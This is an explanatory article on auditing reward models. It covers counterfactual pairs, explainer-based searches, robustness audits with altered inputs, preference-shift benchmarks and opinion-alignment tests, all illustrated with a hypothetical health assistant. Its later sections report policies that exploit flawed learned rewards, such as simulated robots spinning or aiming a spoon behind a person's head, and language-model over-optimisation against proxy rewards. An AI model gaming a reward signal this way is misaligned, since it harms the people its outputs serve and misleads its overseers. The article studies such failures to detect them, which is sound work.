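Suppose an auditor collects 200 questions about supplements that interact with common medicines, along with the assistant's answers. A rewriter adds a one-sentence warning to each answer, then removes it to produce a second version, and the two versions form a pair. Clinicians prefer the version with the warning in 92 per cent of pairs. The reward model scores that version only 0.05 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8.

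The standard error is 0.8/√200, or about 0.06, so the 95 per cent interval for R(A) runs from about −0.06 to 0.16. Even at the top of that interval, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose the warning only 54 per cent of the time. Matching the clinicians' 92 per cent would take a difference of about 2.4, so the reward model gives the warning almost no weight.

With only 10 pairs, the same average would come with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.6. That is also "not significantly different from zero", but it is too wide to show that the model ignores the factor. The auditor should decide beforehand what size of effect would be negligible, and call the factor ignored only if the whole interval lies within that limit. It also helps to have the same rewriters vary a feature that ought to change the score, such as a plain factual error. If the score doesn't change then either,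 the problem may be in the pairs.

An average near zero can also hide two large effects that cancel. This can happen with the fit between confidence and evidence. Let A be "expresses doubt that the supplement works", and suppose the evidence for the supplement is weak in half of the questions and strong in the other half. A good reward model might add 1 point for doubt when the evidence is weak and subtract 1 when it is strong, so its overall R(A) is 0. The judge win rate over all questions could easily be 0.5. A reward model that ignored a feature that didn't matter would get the same two numbers.

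Splitting the questions by strength of evidence separates a model that tracks the fit from one that ignores doubt. For added doubt, the first gets +1 when the evidence is weak and −1 when it is strong, while the second gets 0 in both cases. A model that rewards an assured tone gets something like −1 in both. It responds strongly to doubt but still omits the factor, because its response doesn't depend on the evidence. A search over general descriptions of responses would probably miss this, since the factor lies in how the response relates to the prompt. Someone has to know to split the questions by strength of evidence.

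### How large is a large difference?

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would make every R(A) ten times as large without changing the model's rankings. The Bradley-Terry probabilities in the warning example are meaningful only if the model's scores match how often people choose each response, which they often don't. R(A) can also be compared with the usual spread of scores among different responses to the same prompt.

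Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 points for a warning, and its scores for the health assistant's answers to one question typically differ by about 2 points. The warning will then almost never decide which of 16 answers best-of-n selection picks, so the reward model ignores it for practical purposes. If the scores typically differ by only 0.1 points, the warning will decide the choice quite often.

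The published figures also need to be compared with the range of scores a model gives. Revel and colleagues report that their reward model's scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2, so the 2.09 points for harmlessness are about a seventh of the full range. Wang and colleagues' 2.52 for invented detail is harder to put in context. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes example scores from another Skywork model, which gave 0.3 to a muddled answer to "Why can cattle fly?" and 7.1 to a sensible one. If the two models' scales are similar, inventing details is worth more than a third of that gap. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the effect is substantial.

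### Other ways to search

*RewardExplainer* starts with two responses that the reward model has scored differently. A language model, the explainer, proposes features that could explain the gap, such as "answers the question directly before adding context". A rewriter then adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher one falls, the explanation passes. He et al. train the explainer to prefer passing explanations to failing ones, so it improves at explaining that reward model.

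After this training, 38 to 48 per cent of its explanations passed on pairs it hadn't seen, depending on the reward model and the explainer. The figure was 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o without the training and 19 to 23 per cent for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of features. So even the best explainer's explanations failed more than half the time. An explanation can also pass by chance, since two edits that moved the score at random would both move it in the right direction a quarter of the time.

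He and colleagues extracted six suspicious patterns from 50 pairs scored by one reward model. Two would worry the health company: wording more definite than the content warrants, and precise-looking uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence" with nothing behind it. A reward model that favors both could overrate an overconfident answer as well as an imitation of a careful one. But because the method starts from gaps in the score, it explains only features that affect the score. Any sign of an omitted factor would be among the failed explanations, which a clinician could read for features that should have affected the score.

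*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) looks for biases in language models that judge which of two answers is better. It starts with pairs in which one answer is known to be wrong, so it doesn't need a second judge's opinion. A stronger "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer to include a known bias, such as extra length, and the judge under test picks an answer and explains its choice. When the judge picks the wrong answer, it has to justify its reasoning further, and the teacher searches that justification for new biases. A new bias counts as valid if adding it to wrong answers in a separate test set, JudgeBench, raises the judge's error rate.

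Researchers found between 14 and 48 valid biases in each of seven models. They counted a bias as valid if it raised the error rate by any amount, and with about 620 questions, some small rises will be due to chance. Their clearer result comes from JudgeBench-Pro, a harder test they built from biased answers that had fooled one model. Four of five other large models did no better than guessing on it, and GPT-4o was wrong 74.7 per cent of the time. These error rates would be lower on ordinary questions, because the test uses questions chosen for being misleading.

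In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) find the reward model's errors by generating new responses rather than editing existing ones. Their method, REFORM, uses a policy trained on the preference data, which should write good responses. At each step, it takes the policy's most likely next words and chooses among them to lower the reward model's score. The result should be a good response with a low score. To get bad responses with high scores, they train a second policy on reversed labels and choose words that raise the score.

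Two other AI models checked whether the good responses were still good. REFORM found good responses with low scores more effectively than random edits or prompts based on a list of features, but it had no such advantage in finding bad responses with high scores. Good responses with low scores are especially relevant here because the reward model may have ignored whatever made them good. REFORM doesn't identify what that was, so someone still has to read the examples. It also relies on a policy trained on the same preference data to determine what counts as good. If those data don't favor drug warnings, training on them wouldn't particularly encourage the policy to write them.

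In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for features that a short piece of code can check, such as whether a text contains the word "never". A language model proposes the features from unlabelled examples, and each must predict the labels in two separate parts of the data. A rewriter then removes each remaining feature from the text to see whether the trained model's prediction changes. In tests on two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, nine of ten features affected one model and six affected the other. One of the features most strongly correlated with the labels affected neither model.

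They also applied the first two steps to the preference pairs in RewardBench 2, without a reward model, so those results describe only the data. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals were always on the preferred side, so a reward model could do well on many of those questions by recognising apologies. None of the 95 candidates for the questions on following precise instructions predicted the label. Code can count list items and headings, but it can't easily check whether a claim fits the evidence, so this method can't find the health assistant's most important factor.

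All of these methods examine only the reward model's inputs and outputs. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build a reward model whose internal features an auditor can read. They train a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used, on a language model's internal activity. The reward score is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's tens of thousands of features, only a small number of which are active for any one response. GPT-4o names each feature from texts that activate it. A feature it named for harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one it named for ethical considerations has a positive weight. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the ordinary reward models in the comparison, so the readable design did not reduce accuracy on that benchmark.

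In principle, this is the most direct test for an omitted factor. The auditor would find the feature that activates on drug warnings, for example, and check whether its weight is near zero. But there may be no such feature, or several that each cover part of it, and many features are never named because they rarely activate. The names are also imprecise, and one of the texts behind "ethical considerations" is a stock closing line that invites further questions. A company that already has an ordinary reward model would also have to train a new one to run this test.

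| Method | What it needs | What it could reveal about an ignored factor |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Scores, rewriters and a judge | R(A) near 0 with J(A) far from 0.5, if the auditor keeps the discarded candidates |
| He and colleagues | Scores, and training for an explainer | Failed explanations that an expert considers important |
| Lai and colleagues | A judge that explains itself, and questions with known answers | Little directly, since it looks for features that mislead |
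| Pathmanathan and Huang | Scores, and two policies with access to their word probabilities | Good responses with low scores, without a reason |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Labelled data, plus the model for the last step | Features that predict the label but don't affect the model, if code can detect them |
| Zhang and colleagues | A reward model built for the purpose | Named features with weights near zero |

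Counterfactual pairs are the most practical way to test how an existing reward model treats a feature like drug warnings. They require only the model's scores, and they give a numerical result for any feature that a rewriter can add and someone can judge.

### When the judge misses the same thing

Most of these searches depend on an AI judge to decide what matters. If the judge leaves out the same factor as the reward model, J(A) will be near 0.5 and R(A) near 0, and the factor will look unimportant. The judge and the reward model are usually both language models trained on similar text, so they may well leave out the same factors.

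Revel and colleagues found a pattern that fits this concern. They compared an AI labeller's choices with the human labels on pairs that a reward model got right both before and after training on them, and on pairs it got wrong both times. The labeller agreed with the humans on 86 per cent of the first group but only 34 per cent of the second, so it usually shared the reward model's persistent disagreements with the human labels. Many of those labels may have been wrong, and Revel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to noisy data. Either way, agreement between a reward model and an AI judge is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people.

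Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, as long as the judge is capable and broadly shares human values. That seems right for triple spaces, but less convincing for one of their 17 candidates. When people ask for confirmation of a conspiracy theory, some answers suggest seeing a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. The judge preferred answers without this suggestion, and the researchers agreed that it was undesirable. It does read badly after a flat refusal. But a clinician might want it in some of those conversations, and a health company that treated it as a bias and trained it away could create a new omission.

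The auditor can avoid relying on the judge's opinion by using questions with known answers, as Lai and colleagues did, but these cover only factors that make an answer right or wrong. The auditor can also give the judge information the reward model lacks, such as a database of drug interactions. This helps when the judge lacks facts, but not when it gives little weight to a consideration that matters.

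For those, people have to judge the pairs. To build JudgeBench-Pro, Lai and colleagues trained four annotators and had at least two check each pair with a clear answer. They removed 163 of 1,341 apparent mistakes, about 12 per cent, because the two answers turned out to agree. Ravuru and Srivastava had a sample of 100 edits checked and found that 6 had changed the correct label. An audit without human checks would have counted such cases as failures of the model.

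The health company could keep the clinicians' workload manageable by not asking them to judge everything. With 20 factors, 30 pairs for each and two clinicians per pair, there would be 1,200 judgements, which would take 40 hours at two minutes each. If the true win rate for a factor were 80 per cent, an estimate from 30 pairs would usually be within about 15 percentage points of it. That is enough to tell whether the factor matters, but not to measure the win rate precisely.

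The 20 factors that the company sends to the clinicians should include some that the search flagged and some that both the judge and the reward model treated as unimportant. Reviewing the flagged features will catch false alarms, but any omission that the judge shares with the reward model will be in the second group.

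## Testing with altered inputs and unfamiliar domains

Once clinicians have confirmed that a factor matters, the health company needs a test it can repeat on every new version of its reward model. The test is a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution, with the correct outcome written down beforehand.

The auditor can build a test set by slightly altering familiar pairs that have trusted labels. This takes little work, and a failure is easy to trace because only one thing changed. It suits narrow questions, such as whether typos make the model misjudge responses. The auditor can also collect prompts, responses or preferences unlike those in training. This takes more work, because someone has to label the new material, and failures are harder to explain. But the auditor needs new material to test unfamiliar domains, because edited recipe questions won't show whether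 the model can judge answers to medical ones.

### Alterations that should and should not change the score

Most published tests on altered inputs make a change that shouldn't matter, such as adding extra spaces, and check that the reward model's preference stays the same. A model that ignores a factor passes every test of this sort, and even a model that gave every response a score of 5 would pass.

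To find an omitted factor, the auditor has to change something that should affect the score and check whether it does. Counterfactual pairs do this by editing the response. Editing the prompt instead is often cleaner, because a rewriter working on a response may also correct its grammar.

Suppose someone asks about a supplement for knee pain. Response W includes a warning about blood thinners, and response S is the same advice without it. In prompt x₁ the user takes no medicines, and in prompt x₂ they take a blood thinner. The auditor computes

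D = [r(x₂, W) − r(x₂, S)] − [r(x₁, W) − r(x₁, S)]

where r is the score. Anything the model adds for the prompt alone cancels out, and so does any general liking for longer answers.

| Reward model | W minus S, no medicines | W minus S, blood thinner | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the interaction | −0.3 | +1.2 | 1.5 |
| Ignores warnings | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Rewards every warning | +1.2 | +1.2 | 0 |

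All three models could pass a test with typos. A test that only added warnings to answers for people on blood thinners would catch the second model but not the third.

The same design works when the score should not change. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped a demographic attribute in the prompt and scored identical responses under both versions. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave systematically higher scores when the prompt's attribute was white or male. A bonus that depends only on the prompt can't affect best-of-n selection, so this bias may be less serious than it sounds, but it would matter to a company that used raw scores to compare answers given to different users. The paper also found that the model scores content higher when it is tailored to whichever version of the prompt is being used. This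 second bias can affect which response is selected, and training would reinforce it.

### From one pair to a verdict

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns the no-change test into a statistical audit. For each labelled pair, it computes the reward model's confidence before and after an alteration, where confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the model gives to the preferred response. For example, if the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other scores 0.8, confidence is 0.77. If typos in the prompt narrow the difference from 1.2 to 0.9, confidence falls to 0.71. An accuracy test would not detect this drop because the model still ranks the pair correctly.

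Doing this for N pairs gives N drops, some of which may be negative. The audit then computes

effect size = mean drop / standard deviation of the drops

t = effect size × √N

With 400 pairs, a mean drop of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the effect size is 0.2 and t is 4.

The audit uses a permutation test to check whether chance could produce a t of 4. If the typos had no systematic effect, a drop of a given size should be as likely as a rise of the same size, so the computer flips the sign of each drop at random, recalculates t, and repeats this B times. If c of the recalculated values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). With 9,999 repetitions and no recalculated value reaching 4, p is 0.0001. Zang and colleagues chose this test because the drops often don't follow a normal distribution, though with 400 pairs an ordinary t-test would usually give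 much the same answer.

A tiny effect can also be statistically significant if there are enough pairs. With 40,000 pairs and the same standard deviation, a mean drop of 0.004 would also give a t of 4. The audit therefore requires a margin m, the largest effect the auditor will tolerate, and the verdict in the example depends entirely on m. There is no standard value, and Zang and colleagues leave the choice to the user.

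They also use the margin in two different ways. Under their definition, a model is suitable if its average confidence falls by no more than m, but their decision rule compares m with the effect size. If the company sets m at 0.1, the model meets the definition because the mean drop is 0.04, but fails the rule because the effect size is 0.2. The rule is never more lenient than the definition. Confidence can't change by more than 1, so the standard deviation can't meaningfully exceed 1, and dividing by it never makes a positive drop smaller.

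For a release decision, a margin on the drop itself is easier to interpret, and the mean drop should be reported with an interval. In the example, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.02 to 0.06. That result clearly passes if the margin is 0.1 and clearly fails if it is 0.01. If the margin is 0.05, the company needs to test more pairs before it can decide.

The scale of the scores complicates comparisons between models here, as it did for R(A). If an alteration shrinks a score difference from 2 to 1.25, confidence falls by 0.10. If another model's scores are four times as large, the difference shrinks from 8 to 5 and confidence falls by only 0.006, though the two models rank everything identically. Dividing by the standard deviation partly corrects for scale, which is an argument for using the effect size.

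### Testing ten alterations at once

The audit covers ten scenarios. Five alter the prompt by adding quotation marks around it, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typos. The other five alter the responses by substituting synonyms, making them longer, adding Markdown formatting, translating them, or combining translation with extra length and formatting.

The more tests an auditor runs, the more likely it is that at least one produces a false alarm by chance. The classic remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects the auditor reports. With L tests and a limit of α, the auditor finds the largest k for which at least k of the p-values are no greater than αk/L, and reports the tests that meet that threshold. Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030,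 the rest are above 0.2, and α is 0.05. Four p-values are below the k = 4 threshold of 0.020, but the fifth is above the k = 5 threshold of 0.025, so the auditor reports four effects.

Zang and colleagues adjust the thresholds by group, since real effects may be more common among alterations to responses than to prompts. They divide each threshold by the estimated share of tests in the group that have no real effect. If that share is half for the response alterations, the thresholds for that group double, and a p-value of 0.030 there becomes significant.

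### What the audit found

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models, mostly on pairs from RM-Bench, a public test set. On its chat questions, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and substituting synonyms did the same for 20. Altering the responses generally did more damage than altering the prompts. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

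The four models with no significant drops may not be robust. One of them, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, had effect sizes of 0.17 to 0.19 in four scenarios, nearly as large as the one in the worked example. With enough pairs, effects of that size would be significant. The results also depend on which pairs the auditor starts with. Under almost every alteration, more models had significant drops on chat questions from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, than on those from RM-Bench.

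Some of the drops may be correct. If someone asks a question in English and both answers are in Chinese, the difference in quality may well matter less to them. Some alterations also unintentionally changed the accuracy of an answer, which a reward model should react to. In the paper's example of a longer answer, the original correctly says that if a month starts on a Monday, the 23rd is a Tuesday, but the longer version says it is a Wednesday. In the synonym example, the original calls a Danish pork dish "roast beef", and the rewrite removes the mistake.

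The audit also looks only for drops in confidence, whereas a two-sided test would detect rises as well. Putting both responses into Markdown made Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B more confident on chat questions (effect size −0.49) and ArmoRM more confident on requests that a system should refuse (−1.89). Zang and colleagues argue that a rise in confidence needs no repair. But for someone looking for stand-in features, a large rise is as informative as a large drop, because formatting shouldn't have that much influence in either direction.

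They also tested whether the audit predicts the results of later training. They chose five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, and trained two policies on each, one with clean prompts and responses and one with altered ones. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse its altered-data policy did against its clean one, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation with the change in the reward model's accuracy was much weaker, at −0.26. There were only ten models, and choosing them from the two ends of the scale tends to inflate a correlation. The policies were also trained on the same kinds of alteration that the audit had used, so the result supports testing for the noise a company expects but provides little evidence about factors that nobody altered.

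### Counting reversed rankings

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) counted how often altering the input makes a reward model pick the wrong response. They applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, usually altering both responses in the same way. Putting quotation marks around both responses might reasonably lower their scores, but it should lower them about equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

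The most revealing test exploited a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the correct solution always gives its final answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one always puts it under an "# Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent, because it had been using the box as a sign of correctness.

Of seven models that output a single score, the one most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. A company that chose a reward model from the original leaderboard might therefore have chosen differently after seeing how its own users type. Some transformations left the rankings mostly intact but changed the scores drastically, which Wu and colleagues expect could make training unstable. Reward Auditor would catch some of these changes because it measures confidence,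 which can change without a reversal. The count of reversals is easier to explain to whoever decides on release, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

Wu and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On difficult chat questions, the penalty cut the average loss of accuracy from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and it helped with transformations not used in training. However, accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 70.6 to 66.4 per cent. Such a penalty can make a model less sensitive to wording, but it doesn't train the model to take drug interactions into account.

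### Unfamiliar prompts and responses

In an early study of unfamiliar inputs, LeVine and colleagues (2023) found that translating the responses lowered accuracy more than translating the prompts. They also measured calibration, which is whether predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. They sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The average gap was 14.5 percentage points in English, 10.8 with translated prompts, 20.0 with translated responses and 19.8 with both translated.

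To vary the size of the shift, the researchers replaced, inserted or deleted words at random. When they altered the responses slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. When they altered the responses heavily, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. This is a problem for the health company because its new answers will look much like the old ones, and the model's confidence was least trustworthy when the text was only slightly unfamiliar.

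When LeVine and colleagues replaced the prompts with random words, accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers had expected. The task was to judge summaries, and the prompt was the text to be summarised. A model whose results barely change when the source text becomes nonsense can't be checking whether the summary is faithful to it, so robustness to this change is a flaw.

They also proposed a detector for unfamiliar inputs that needs only the two scores:

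S = −log(e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

The detector treats a high S, which means that both scores are low, as a sign of unfamiliar text. Given a random English pair and a random translated pair, it ranks the translated pair as less familiar 73 per cent of the time when only the responses are translated, 63 per cent when only the prompts are, and 77 per cent when both are. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. When the threshold was set to limit one kind of error to 5 per cent, the other kind occurred 60 to 72 per cent of the time, so the detector is too weak to use for choosing which answers a person should check.

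The detector treats low scores as a sign of unfamiliar input, so it would flag two bad but ordinary answers as unfamiliar. More importantly here, it would classify an answer that overstates a weak trial in an assured tone as familiar, because a reward model that relies on tone gives that answer a high score.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examines process reward models, which estimate how likely a partial solution to a mathematics problem is to end in the right answer. These models tended to overestimate that likelihood, especially when a weaker language model had written the solution or the problems were harder. Recalibration brought the average error close to zero. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that report their uncertainty along with a score, and checks their calibration on a different dataset from the one used in training. Any audit of calibration should do the same. Recalibration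 is harder for a health assistant than for mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer. It also can't add a factor that the model leaves out. If the model gets drug warnings right half the time, recalibration can only make it report 50 per cent confidence in them.

### The same responses under different preferences

Current reward models are far better at ordinary comparisons than the one LeVine and colleagues tested. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether such models can adapt when the user wants something different. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same task, written in styles that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model reads all four and writes a new prompt for each, designed to make that response the best choice. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt is for a precise legal definition, and another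 is for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers.

In RMGAP, each of the four responses is the right answer to one of the four prompts, so a reward model that ignores the prompt can't do better than chance. Its preference between any two responses is right under one prompt and wrong under the other, so it scores 50 per cent on pairs, and it picks the best of the four 25 per cent of the time. A model passes only if its preferences change with the prompt, so scoring responses on general quality doesn't help.

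| Model | Correct on pairs | Picks the best of four | Same ranking under all paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank the four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rank the four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The first three rows include the best results among the 24 configurations that Zhou and Li tested, and the last row follows from the design. Strong open models thus perform well above chance but are still far from reliable. Size alone doesn't solve the problem, since the large general-purpose models did no better than a dedicated reward model with 8 billion parameters.

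The last column shows the results of a no-change test. Each prompt has two paraphrases, and the model passes if it ranks the four responses in the same order under all three versions. A model that ignored the prompt would pass every time. Similarly, two models trained with direct preference optimisation (which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model) got only about 55 per cent of pairs right, yet their rankings were about as stable as those of the best model in the table.

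RMGAP varies only style, so a model could score 100 per cent on it and still give no weight to whether a claim fits the evidence. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and some of the missing 30 points may come from prompts that don't clearly favour one response. However, two AI reviewers checked the items, and people inspected a fifth of them. All the items are in English. The design is more useful to the health company than the published score. The company could replace the five dimensions of style with the user's medicines, age and symptoms, and have clinicians write the prompts.

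### Whose opinions the score favours

None of these tests detects a change in who judges the responses. For that, the auditor needs data on what different groups of people think, which Yang (2025) takes from opinion surveys in *Reward Model Perspectives*. The reward model scores each possible answer to a survey question, and the softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Yang then compares these with the share of a group that chose each answer.

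Suppose a question has three ordered answers, from "not worried" to "very worried". The model's shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a group's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving 0.3 of the total two steps, a distance of 0.6. The largest possible distance is 2, so the alignment is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7.

Yang tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American surveys and compared each model's answers with those of 60 groups. The models had similar rankings of which groups they matched most closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference, which suggests that a company can't fix a mismatch by describing its users in the prompt.

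A model's overall alignment with people is harder to interpret. In a second dataset, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. Softmax depends on the scale of the scores, so a model whose scores barely differ produces nearly equal shares and will look well aligned with a divided public. The ranking of groups is probably more informative. The models are also old, since Yang gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024.

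*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluates newer models on pairs built from existing tests of social bias. Leading open models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred gender and occupational ones, and the two tendencies cancelled out in the overall score. A model's rank on standard benchmarks did not predict its gender or occupational bias. The models that avoided stereotypes most strongly even preferred an irrelevant response to a coherent one that contained a stereotype, so a model can do well on a bias test because it puts avoiding stereotypes above relevance.

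The health company could ask clinicians, patients and its original crowd workers the same 100 questions about tone, caution and when to recommend a doctor, then check which group's choices the reward model matches best. General opinion surveys would be of little use to the company.

### Choosing alterations for a particular setting

Published lists of alterations are a reasonable start, but some of the alterations, such as random usernames, are rare in medical questions. The company should look at what people actually send, such as dictated questions with transcription errors, pasted laboratory results, and questions in two languages at once. These provide the no-change tests, and the clinicians' list of factors provides the rest. Someone should write down the expected result for each alteration before running the test.

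| Alteration | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Add transcription errors to the question | The same answer wins | The model is sensitive to noise |
| Turn both answers into bulleted lists | The same answer wins | Format is a stand-in feature |
| Change the user's name | The same answer wins | Names influence the preference |
| Say that the user takes a blood thinner | The answer with the warning moves ahead | The model ignores interactions, or always rewards warnings |
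| Replace small, conflicting trials in the supplied evidence with large, consistent ones | The assured answer overtakes the hedged one | The model judges tone without the evidence |

Which group an alteration belongs in can depend on the question. The user's age shouldn't affect advice about cleaning a water bottle, but it may well affect advice about a sleeping pill. A clinician should therefore read a sample of the altered pairs to confirm the expected result and catch rewrites that changed other details by mistake, such as the day of the week.

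The company should report the two groups of results separately. Suppose it runs 100 tests in which a harmless change to the prompt should leave the preferred answer the same, and 100 pairs of prompts where the preferred answer should switch. A reward model that ignores the prompt would pass every test in the first group and pick the right answer for one prompt in each pair in the second. Its average score would be 75 per cent, higher than any model's accuracy on RMGAP.

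## Training a policy against the reward model as a test

A fixed test contains only responses that existed when the auditor built it. Once the health company trains its assistant against the reward model, the assistant will write new high-scoring answers, and the auditor may never have seen similar ones. Those answers and their prompts make up the policy-induced distribution. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs on the training prompts, so its accuracy on other text can mislead. The auditor therefore has to optimise against the reward model before release and judge the results by some other measure.

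### A learned reward that prefers its own bad policy

The clearest demonstration uses simulated robots, whose true reward is a known formula. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) first trained a good policy on the true reward. They then produced behaviour of varying quality by replacing anywhere from none to all of the policy's actions with random ones. From 324 recordings, they formed all 52,326 possible pairs and labelled each pair using the true reward. They trained a small neural network to learn a reward from these labels, then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

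In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In the other two tasks, a robot has to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on their arm.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 and 3.4 |
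| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The high test accuracy rules out a badly fitted reward model. The low success rates show that something went wrong, but the training algorithm could be to blame. The last column settles that. If training had simply failed to find good behaviour, the good policy would have the higher learned score. Instead, in all three tasks

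learned reward(own policy) > learned reward(good policy), while true reward(own policy) < true reward(good policy)

so a better training algorithm would not have helped.

A fourth task, HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, shows the other outcome. With the largest dataset, the learned reward gave the good policy 816 points and the policy trained against it 191. The poor result came from the training run and is little evidence against the reward model.

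### Why the robots failed

In the feeding task, the learned reward used the signed difference between the spoon and the mouth along one axis, when it should have used the distance. Almost all the recorded movements took place in front of the person's face, where the two quantities shrink together. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the distance is 10 but the signed difference is −10, which the learned reward scored higher than the 0 at the mouth. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The reward model had the right feature as an input but learned the wrong function of it, so it would have passed a check that it responds to the spoon's position.

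The Reacher arm trained against the learned reward folded up and spun. In the training data, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm on the recordings, and the model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But spinning raised the speed far beyond anything in the data, which made the speed term larger than the rest of the reward.

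Speed is a distractor in this task, an input that the true reward ignores. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors from the reward model's input, Reacher's performance improved drastically, and it worsened as they left more of them in. Removing distractors did not help with feeding, because the misused feature there affects the true reward.

They also hid features that matter. Without information about the food, the learned reward produced a feeding policy that succeeded only 4.0 per cent of the time, against 97.3 per cent with full information. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time although it couldn't see the food either, so the missing information did its damage through the reward model. (The 97.3 per cent is far above the 60.3 per cent in the table, so results on this task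 clearly depend on details of the set-up.)

The researchers also added simulated human errors to the preference labels and compared the learned rewards with the true one using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences with no effect on which policy is best. On behaviour like that in the training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels (0.136 against 0.165). On behaviour that policies produced during training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130), so anyone using a fixed test to choose between the two reward models would have picked the wrong one.

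### What carries over to language models

The failure rates don't apply to language models. These reward models had two small hidden layers, a few dozen numerical inputs at most and no pretraining, and the policies learned from scratch. A language model starts from a reference policy that already writes sensible answers, and developers usually penalise it for moving far from that policy.

The diagnosis does carry over if clinicians' judgements replace the true reward and clinician-approved answers replace the good policy. The comparison has to use the same prompts for both sets of answers, because a reward model's scores can vary between prompts for no meaningful reason.

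| Clinicians prefer | Reward model prefers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approved answers | The trained policy's answers | The reward model is at fault |
| Approved answers | Approved answers | Training did not optimise the score well, so the run says little about the reward model |
| The trained policy's answers | The trained policy's answers | No fault at this level of optimisation |
| The trained policy's answers | Approved answers | The reward model undervalues something, though the policy improved anyway |

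Approved answers that clinicians write from scratch will also differ in style from the assistant's, and a reward model could score them lower for that alone. Having clinicians correct the assistant's answers avoids most of this problem.

### Over-optimisation curves

A single comparison shows whether the final policy is bad but not when it went wrong. To find out when, the auditor needs to plot the true reward against the amount of optimisation.

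In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) drew the first detailed curves of this kind for language models. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses using this model's "gold" scores, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

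They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted two formulas for the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, or n is about 1,400. At n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried, it falls to 1.16. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

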